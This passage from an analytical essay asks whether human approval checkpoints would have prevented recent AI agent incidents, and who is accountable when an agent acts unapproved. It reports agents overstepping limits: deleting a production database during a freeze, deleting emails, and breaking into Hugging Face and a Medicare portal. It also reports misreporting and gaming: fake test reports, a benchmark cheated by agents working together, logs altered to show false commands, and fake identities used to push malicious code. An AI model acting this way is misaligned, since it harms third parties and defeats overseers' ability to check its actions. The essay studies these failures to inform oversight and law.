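None of these studies tested the reviewer a company would most want at a checkpoint, someone who is trained, knows the system, has time to look and receives only a few high-stakes requests, nearly all of them legitimate. Danger was rare for Anthropic's testers, but they had no stake in the code. Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers time and information, but every other request was harmful. They warn that professionals who rarely see harmful requests may behave differently.

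Expertise might not help as much as companies hope. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, stronger programmers found more hidden mistakes. But Li and colleagues found that technical experts were often more susceptible to a compromised agent, because they trusted its process and paid less attention to its content. An expert reviewing a database migration could make the same mistake by confirming that the agent followed the usual procedure without noticing that it connected to the wrong database.

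Harmful requests are rare, which makes this reviewer's job hard and also makes it slow to study. To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to judge about 96,000 requests, which would take nearly 900 hours at 33 seconds each. Planting harmful requests more often would take less time, but it would teach the reviewers to expect them. Companies with large engineering teams already handle that many approvals in their normal work and could add a few fake harmful requests that would do no damage if approved, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for testing overseers. Until one of these companies publishes its results, there is no measured catch rate to support Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes production changes themselves.

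## Whether a human approver would have prevented recent agent incidents

Experiments that measure how often people catch harmful requests start by showing them one. In most of the agent incidents that became public between July 2025 and August 2026, nobody saw such a request, so nobody had a chance to refuse it. To judge whether approval would have prevented an incident, it helps to ask whether a person received a request before the agent acted, whether the request would have looked harmful at that step, and whether the same harm could have followed even if a person had approved every step.

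The agent that deleted the "billing-fix" branch during an overnight clean-up did not ask anyone for approval. A human approver might have saved the branch but probably would not have, because deleting a branch with no changes in four months looks routine. A developer who approved the deletions one by one could have lost the same work.

### Accidents an attentive approver could have stopped

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent did this during a freeze on all changes, after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without his approval. SFist (2025) quotes one of his directives as "always show all proposed changes before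 implementing".

Lemkin had asked for a human checkpoint, but his request was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the surrounding software blocked the command. He tried to freeze the code again on July 20, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds. He concluded that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

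A real permission prompt would have been easy for Lemkin to answer, because the right response to any change during a freeze is no. He wouldn't have needed to understand the command, which matters for a product whose maker promotes it to people with no programming skills. He might still have clicked "allow" out of habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did, but he was already worried about what the agent was doing.

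Approval would have done less to counter the agent's false statements. Lemkin said it had been covering up bugs with invented data and fake reports. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the database. He recovered the data, and later told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account. An approver who relies on an agent's test reports can approve every step and still release broken software if those reports are false.

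Replit's chief executive announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The planning mode lets the user decide whether to proceed before work begins. Separating the databases protects the live data even if the user approves a harmful change.

In February 2026, an agent also ignored a request to wait. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run around the clock on a user's computer. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It began deleting emails from her main inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

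*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue thought her main inbox had been too large. When an agent's working record of a session fills up, the software compresses it to keep the agent running, and Yue said her instruction disappeared in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

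Yue was on the loop, since she noticed the deletions and tried to stop them, but her remote commands had no effect. A lock that held each deletion until she approved it would still have worked after the compression, because it wouldn't have depended on what the agent retained. She would probably have refused the first request, since she was expecting a list of suggestions.

Even an inattentive person might have limited the damage if the software had asked about each email separately. If that person had refused deletions at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, with each decision independent of the last, they would have approved about six on average before refusing one. In practice, someone who has clicked "allow" six times may be more likely to click it again. If the agent had asked once for permission to clean up the whole inbox, the person would have had only one chance to notice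 the problem.

Anthropic's internal log contains similar accidents. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production system. Anthropic attributes these accidents to overreach, which can look like reasonable problem-solving.

It has also described three near-misses that auto mode blocked. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control of the account.

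How easily a person would have caught these incidents depends on what the approval prompt showed. A prompt that included "2,000 pods" would alarm most engineers. A developer who had just watched an upload fail might welcome an alternative site and not notice that it was public. To spot the excessive billing access, an approver would need to know what each role permits, and a request to grant access would appear to match what the person had asked for.

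In another of Anthropic's examples, adapted from the same log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. The user would have an advantage over an automated reviewer here because she knows what her job is called. A prompt that displayed the name would probably have been enough for her to catch the mistake.

These incidents mostly support the view that removing approval makes harm more frequent. People have wiped databases, deleted the wrong emails and granted excessive privileges without help from AI. A competent approver would let a few such actions through and stop others. But a model blocked the near-misses, so they are evidence for having some reviewer, not necessarily a human one. Anthropic also chose which of its successes to describe, so those examples can't show how often auto mode missed something similar.

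### Harm built from ordinary-looking steps

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs counted in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

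In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently because it had mistaken the project for part of its task. The agent proposed the code as a fix for a crash, then created other identities to support the proposal and wrote to the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept.

Many of these steps would look acceptable in a permission prompt because people open accounts, propose fixes, comment on each other's code and email maintainers every day. Willison (2026) quotes one of the agent's comments, "I reviewed the code myself." An approver who saw only that comment would have no reason to refuse it. The comment was deceptive because the same agent had written the code under another name, which only someone who had followed the run would know.

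However, an approver who knew the limits of the test could have stopped the agent without understanding its plan. The agent's task was to attack a simulated network, and AISI had given it internet access so that it could download tools. Any request to write to a stranger or post on a public site would have been outside the task, even if the message looked harmless. A checkpoint on sending anything out would also have let the agent read and download without constant interruptions.

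AISI had no such checkpoint. Its security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff ended every run within an hour. The monitoring covered the institute's systems in general and wasn't built to watch the agents as they worked. AISI says purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now adding some.

People outside the institute did the checking instead. A maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused to accept it. Someone else warned publicly that it contained malware. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

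The maintainer had advantages that an agent's own user often lacks. They received one specific proposal, could read all of the code and had no stake in whether the agent finished its task. This is some evidence that someone other than the user who assigned the task should approve important actions.

The maintainer also faced deception, which a user clicking through ordinary prompts normally doesn't. The agent invented supporters to create pressure, and when someone challenged its proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A less experienced or busier volunteer might have given in. The maintainer had never agreed to supervise AISI's experiment, so by running it without approval, the institute shifted the work of checking to strangers.

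This kind of protection exists only when somebody else has to accept what the agent does. A software project can refuse code, and a bank can hold a payment. The deletion of Yue's emails had no recipient who could have refused it.

### Conduct that nobody requested or knew about

A maintainer's refusal can also provoke further harm. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human in the loop for new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

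The agent needed someone's approval to change Matplotlib, but it could publish on its own blog without any. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when people had read its post but not his account. The code would not have been merged anyway, because the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.

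The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. He said he did not start the attack or read it before it was published, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had told the agent to find software projects, fix bugs and submit the fixes on a schedule, and otherwise sent it short messages such as "Respond how you want." He had also given it a personality file that told it to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down." Shambaugh believes him, though nobody has independently confirmed the account.

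Most people would have seen a problem with the post if the agent had asked permission to publish it, because it named a private individual and attacked him for turning down a piece of code. It is less certain that this operator would have objected, since he seems to have been curious about what the agent would do next. He says that when the agent told him it was getting negative feedback, he replied, "You should act more professional." He left it running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why to Shambaugh.

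If the operator had approved the post, Shambaugh would have suffered much the same harm, but a person would have chosen to attack him. The operator had encouraged combative behaviour in general, but says he did not choose a target or read the post. This is close to the hypothetical case of an agent that harasses a company's departing customers without anyone at the company knowing.

In the largest case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of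 the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They ran their own code on the company's servers and moved further into its systems. The investigation didn't cover the extent of the damage. Working out what the agents had done took OpenAI six days and about $400,000 worth of API credits.

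Nobody was asked to approve any of this. A competent employee would have refused to attack another company, but the early steps would have been harder to judge. Fetching software packages is routine, and in a hacking test many legitimate commands look like attacks. An approver would have had to notice that the target had changed, much as AISI's staff would have had to notice that a message was leaving the simulation.

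Approving every action would also have been unworkable at this scale. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds on an ordinary prompt. At that rate, reading each message and file once would take over 300 hours, so three people would have had to work day and night to keep up. This doesn't count the agents' other actions. Requiring approval for every action would have prevented the attack mainly by making the experiment impractical. A more realistic checkpoint would have covered only contact with systems outside the test.

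Even that checkpoint would have worked only if the approver saw the true action. Some agents developed a way to make the record show one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. The deception was aimed at the benchmark's automated scorer, and there is no evidence that it was aimed at people. But a person who approved commands from a display that an agent could alter might have approved every step of the attack without knowing it.

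The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in quickly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* records one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take any part. The agents also adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage their shared work, which gave the group a form of approval that involved no human.

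If hundreds of human employees had been told to attack another company, some would probably have refused, warned a manager or told the press. One agent did refuse, but this changed nothing because no person was there to see it. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to the argument about soldiers and conscience, although nobody had ordered the attack.

### Which cases point to a change in kind

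| Incident | Did a person receive a request? | Would it have looked harmful? | Could the harm have followed with every step approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | No, although the user had asked for one | Yes, because of the freeze | Yes, through an inattentive click |
| Yue's emails | No, although the user had asked for one | Yes, because she expected only suggestions | Yes, if one approval covered the whole inbox |
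| Anthropic's log | Not in the three blocked cases, where a model acted as reviewer | Sometimes | Yes, especially where the danger lay in a technical detail |
| Attack on Shambaugh | No, by the operator's account | Yes, to most people | Yes, with a permissive operator |
| Malicious code in AISI's tests | Only the outside maintainers | The code did, but many of the messages did not | Yes, if the approver saw each message alone |
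| Attack on Hugging Face | No | The attack did, but many earlier steps did not | Possibly, if the display showed false commands |

The answers in the last column look similar, but the cases differ in how much a careful approver could have caught. In the Replit and email cases, the approver would have had to be careless to allow the action. In AISI's tests, a careful approver could have allowed several of the messages because nothing in them showed that one agent was behind several identities. More attention wouldn't have solved that problem, but seeing the whole run or having a rule against outside contact might have.

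The attacks on Shambaugh, Hugging Face and the open-source project are some evidence that removing approval changes the kind of harm. A competent approver who could see what these actions were would never have allowed them. No institute would knowingly approve an attack on an unrelated project, and no company would want its benchmark agents to break into another company. Someone who expected only more accidents like Replit's would have prepared backups and narrower database permissions, which would not have helped Shambaugh.

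Someone who holds the frequency view can rightly point out that the harm to victims is not new, because people have always written attack posts, planted malicious code and broken into servers. But in the past, a person had to intend that harm. A software company could reasonably assume that it wouldn't attack other organisations unless an employee chose to. OpenAI and AISI can no longer assume this about their own tests.

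None of the incidents supports the stronger claim that the worst outcomes are now more severe. Lemkin recovered his data, the maintainer refused the code, and human attackers have broken into companies before. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that many agents can cooperate on something harmful within days, but its consequences for the company are far too unclear to call it worse than an ordinary breach.

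Lemkin and Yue thought they had a checkpoint, the operator of MJ Rathbun never wanted one, and the tests at OpenAI and AISI ran without approval by design, so it is also misleading to say that someone removed a checkpoint in each case. These incidents show what can happen without a working checkpoint, but they aren't before-and-after comparisons. The same agents, with the same tasks and access, might have caused different harm if a person had approved everything without reading it.

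### Incidents that never become public

Publicly reported incidents are a poor sample of what goes wrong. An agent deleting a database against instructions is newsworthy, as is an AI safety director rushing to save her inbox from an agent. If a developer approves the wrong deletion, her colleagues will probably call it a mistake and restore the backup without reporting it publicly.

Approval can look much safer than it is if the public is less likely to hear about accidents caused by approved actions. Suppose approved and unapproved actions each cause 1,000 serious accidents a year, and the public hears about one in 200 of the accidents from approved actions and one in 20 of those from unapproved actions. It would know of 5 accidents with approval and 50 without. Ten out of eleven known accidents would then involve no approval, even though both kinds of action caused the same number.

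Harm also occurs after human approval. Michigan's human reviewers let through many false accusations of fraud, and Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in Claude Code sessions with manual approval, although allow-rules may have approved some of those actions automatically. Shambaugh describes a smaller example that followed from his own case. Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed to him quotations he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. The fabrication became public largely because Shambaugh was already writing about the incident.

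The reports also rely on few witnesses. Yue's posts are the source for most accounts of her emails, yet those accounts differ on what happened. TechBriefly says that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman says it deleted her entire inbox. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the figure as hundreds. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent only "attempted" to delete emails. In the Replit case, some of the most quoted details, such as the claim that the agent "panicked", came from the agent itself, and its explanation may not describe what caused the deletion.

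Both large incidents happened in tests with some safeguards turned off. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block hacking. AISI also turned off such filters, allowed internet access and, in some runs, gave the agents faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up this way attacked real targets.

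The 10 runs out of 122 therefore don't give a rate for ordinary use. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task. MJ Rathbun was also running outside any test, though its personality file encouraged confrontation. It is still unclear how often an agent with ordinary instructions would do something comparable.

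The organisations involved had some control over what became known. OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information. The investigators say that, beyond what they noted, OpenAI held back nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They found several errors in its analysis and expect more remain. AISI investigated itself and declined interview requests from Scientific American, though it plans a review by METR.

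METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agent tried to deceive people, according to The Decoder. To judge how well human approval works, investigators would also have to record whether anyone received an approval request and exactly what it displayed. They would need the same details for accidents that followed an approval. Companies could collect them by checking a random sample of sessions for damage instead of waiting for complaints.

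## Who is accountable for an action nobody approved

When nobody approved an agent's action, someone still has to work out who should answer for it. If a developer deletes the "billing-fix" branch by hand, the colleague who loses her work knows whom to ask for an explanation, but if an agent deletes it overnight, she could ask the developer who scheduled the clean-up, the manager who let agents into the repository or the company that sells the agent. Each might have a fair reason to blame another. If none of them can rightly be held accountable for the loss, there is an accountability gap.

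### Four responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias (2004) gave the problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap*, which concerns machines that keep learning while in use. Ordinarily, an operator or manufacturer answers for a machine because they know how it behaves and can decide whether to run it. A learning machine changes with experience, so even its manufacturer can't predict what it will do later. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame the operator or manufacturer for something they could neither foresee nor control. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible under the traditional rules.

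The model inside a coding agent usually stays fixed while the agent works, so the agent doesn't learn in quite this sense. But Matthias's argument depends on unpredictability, and an agent that chooses its own rule for which branches count as old is unpredictable enough for it to apply.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that blame is only part of the problem. They distinguish four gaps:

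- A culpability gap opens when harm occurs and nobody deserves blame for it. The developer who asked for the clean-up didn't mean to destroy her colleague's work and may not have taken an unreasonable risk.
- A moral accountability gap opens when the people involved can't explain what happened. The developer may be willing to answer for the deletion but have no idea why the agent chose that branch.
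- A public accountability gap opens when citizens can't get an explanation from an institution that has power over them. The people whom Michigan's MIDAS system accused of fraud had a claim to such an explanation.
- An active responsibility gap opens before any harm, when the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent it. A team has this gap if everyone assumes that someone else checks the overnight deletions.

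Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that systems that don't learn can also produce these gaps, because some of the causes are organisational or legal. They therefore doubt that any single law or technical tool will close all four. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the machines, the rules and people's roles together so that the system responds to human reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. This doesn't require a person to approve each action.

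### The choice to deploy

The main reply to Matthias is that someone always chose to deploy the system and set its permissions. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not on how complex the technology becomes. A company that can't predict what an agent will do with deletion rights can withhold them, so if it grants them anyway, it has chosen to take the risk.

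This argument is convincing when the general danger is well known. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, a company can hardly claim to be surprised that an agent deleted something. It can be accountable without having foreseen the loss of this particular branch, just as a speeding driver can be accountable without knowing whom he will hit.

The reply is weaker when the company took sensible precautions and the agent did something unprecedented. Blaming the manager would then seem unfair, although the company could still owe the injured person compensation. People often have to make amends for accidents that weren't their fault, so a culpability gap doesn't have to leave the victim with the loss.

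An action nobody approved can be hard to trace to a single decision. A developer might let an agent run tests, then any Python script, then a monthly clean-up, without ever deciding that it should delete branches unsupervised. In a large company, different people might have made each of those decisions, and the vendor might have chosen the default setting that removed the approval prompts. It is therefore easier to identify a responsible organisation than a responsible person.

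### How an approval click can hide responsibility

People sometimes blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person closest to the system can absorb the blame despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

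One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Many accounts nevertheless blamed the operators. Fault is less clear-cut in the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had given her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

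Experiments suggest that observers tend to blame the human. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When both made an error, they blamed the human more than the machine.

A permission prompt can put a developer in the same position. Suppose a manager chooses an agent, gives it deletion rights and wants the repository tidy by Friday. A junior developer answers 300 prompts a day, including one to delete "billing-fix". She clicks "allow", and the log records her name beside the deletion but not the manager's deadline or the number of prompts. AWS warned about this shift of liability. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a technology chief at Extreme Networks writes that approval can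 become "more of a click than a considered choice", which makes it hard to tell who was responsible when something goes wrong.

If an agent deletes a code branch without asking for approval, the log has no approver's name. A colleague will then ask who gave the agent permission to delete branches and let it run unsupervised. Removing an approval step that was only a formality can therefore make the deployer's responsibility clearer, though it does nothing to protect the branch.

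That benefit isn't guaranteed, because an organisation can find someone else to blame. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role, and the engineer who configures a role can become a crumple zone as easily as the person who clicks "approve". The argument also doesn't apply to an approver who has a real chance to refuse, because that person could properly answer for the decision.

### The agent that entered a Medicare portal

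In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model by giving it research questions to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI never intended to release the model, which ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

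Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, then opened internal files and wrote data to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

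OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, after the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

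OpenAI filled three of the four roles that usually matter in such a case. It set the task as a user would, ran the agent as its deployer and built the model as its developer. The last column of the table lists what each role plausibly owed ethically, which may be more than Australian law required.

| Role | What it knew | What it controlled | What it owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (OpenAI) | The question, but not how the agent would look for the answer | The wording of the task | A task with clear limits |
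| Deployer (OpenAI) | That an agent with reduced safeguards could reach the internet | Access, monitoring and the decision to stop | Live supervision and prompt notice to anyone affected |
| Developer (OpenAI) | How it had trained the model, but not what it would do on this site | Training and built-in safeguards | Tests of how the model reacts when a site refuses it |
| Site operator (Services Australia) | That the portal was old, but nothing of the intrusion until September | The portal's security settings and logs | Reasonable security, a working channel for warnings and an honest public account |

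If a member of the public had asked a released product the same question, the case for blaming them would be very weak, because asking about skin medicines doesn't authorise breaking into a server. Yet if the product used permission prompts, it would have been up to that user to notice that a request to the portal was an intrusion.

OpenAI probably didn't know about the intrusion while it was happening, but it may have had reason to expect one. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used genuine attack techniques against other sites in May and June while looking up ordinary data. If Transluce is right, the warning signs were probably in OpenAI's own records, and not having looked at them would be a weak excuse. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher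 at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that disconnecting the computer from the internet would have been enough. That's true, but it would also have prevented this kind of research, so the more useful criticism is that OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough.

There is no responsibility gap over the delay, because people at OpenAI knew from 12 August what had happened and decided when and how to tell the Australian government. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that this was a mistake. But OpenAI had apparently broken no reporting rule. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that telling the victims of such breaches was at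 their own discretion.

Services Australia's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Martin examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. He suggested that the agent might have just followed the site's directions. Later evidence makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. OpenAI's email described making the server run instructions and creating a test file on it, and the agency's testers confirmed a vulnerability. The open entrance may still have made the intrusion easier. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

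The Australian public had to depend for information on two organisations that both had reason to be embarrassed. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". When Martin wrote on 25 September, neither had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI said in its first email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this. But in its public statement at the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The parliamentary hearing improved public accountability by making a senior executive answer questions in person, but the committee still had to rely largely on OpenAI's account.

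OpenAI seems to have narrowed the active responsibility gap fastest. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models live during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. He said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. This is only one case, reported by the company itself, but the drop in notification time from 83 days to two suggests that much of the original delay came from how OpenAI had organised its work.

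### Laws that require a person

Some laws try to preserve responsibility by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they should stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

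These rules address part of Green's criticism of human oversight policies because they describe a capable overseer instead of just requiring a signature. But they don't require approval of every action or set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could train its staff and install a stop button, and its staff could still approve everything. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but two inattentive people would satisfy that rule on paper.

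Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories anyway, and so would a model looking up health statistics.

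Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

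The word "solely" leaves room for the nominal reviewer that Green criticised, but the EU's Court of Justice restricted that option in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for the applicant. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

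The same reasoning could apply to an agent that rejects job applicants while a manager confirms nearly every rejection. The manager's click wouldn't necessarily make it a human decision. The ruling leaves open how strongly someone must rely on the software before the rule applies. It also covers only decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't help the colleague who lost "billing-fix".

### Laws that assign liability without one

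Courts and legislators can also make an organisation responsible for an action whether or not a person took part in it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy his ticket and claim a discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

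Nobody at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's false answer, but the tribunal held the airline liable because it was responsible for the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal didn't need to find out why the chatbot gave that answer. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned false information that a customer relied on, and an agent that deletes data or breaks into a server raises different legal questions.

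California has written a similar principle into its civil law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest argument that nobody was responsible, but the injured person must still prove the rest of the case. The defendant can still argue that someone else shared the fault, or that the harm was unforeseeable because the machine was unpredictable, which was Matthias's worry.

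The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective. Courts can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. These rules help people who know that an agent harmed them but can't see how the agent works.

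The directive lets individuals claim compensation, mainly for injury, property damage and the destruction of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but the software team that lost "billing-fix" would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach if no individual suffered one of these losses.

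Criminal law has the most difficulty with an action nobody chose. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, thinks AI agents are "a poor fit" for Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. An agent can't legally hold an intention, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person in it had the required intention and knowledge. Australian law sometimes lets prosecutors do this by showing that a company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but nobody has tested that argument in this case. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law, though no court has ruled on that.

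On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the incident. One, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is to consider a new offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. A prosecutor would have to show that the company hadn't taken reasonable precautions, but not that anyone intended the intrusion. This would narrow the culpability gap, because a company can be at fault for poor precautions even when it couldn't have predicted the particular action.

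The review also recommended mandatory reporting, and companies that report in time would probably receive some protection from penalties. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and without that protection, companies would have a reason not to search theirs.

### Finding out which agent acted, and why

Legislators can decide in advance who must pay, which can close much of the gap in compensation and part of the gap in culpability. But victims can't use those rules without knowing whose agent did the damage. They may also want an explanation, and the developers need one to keep it from happening again.

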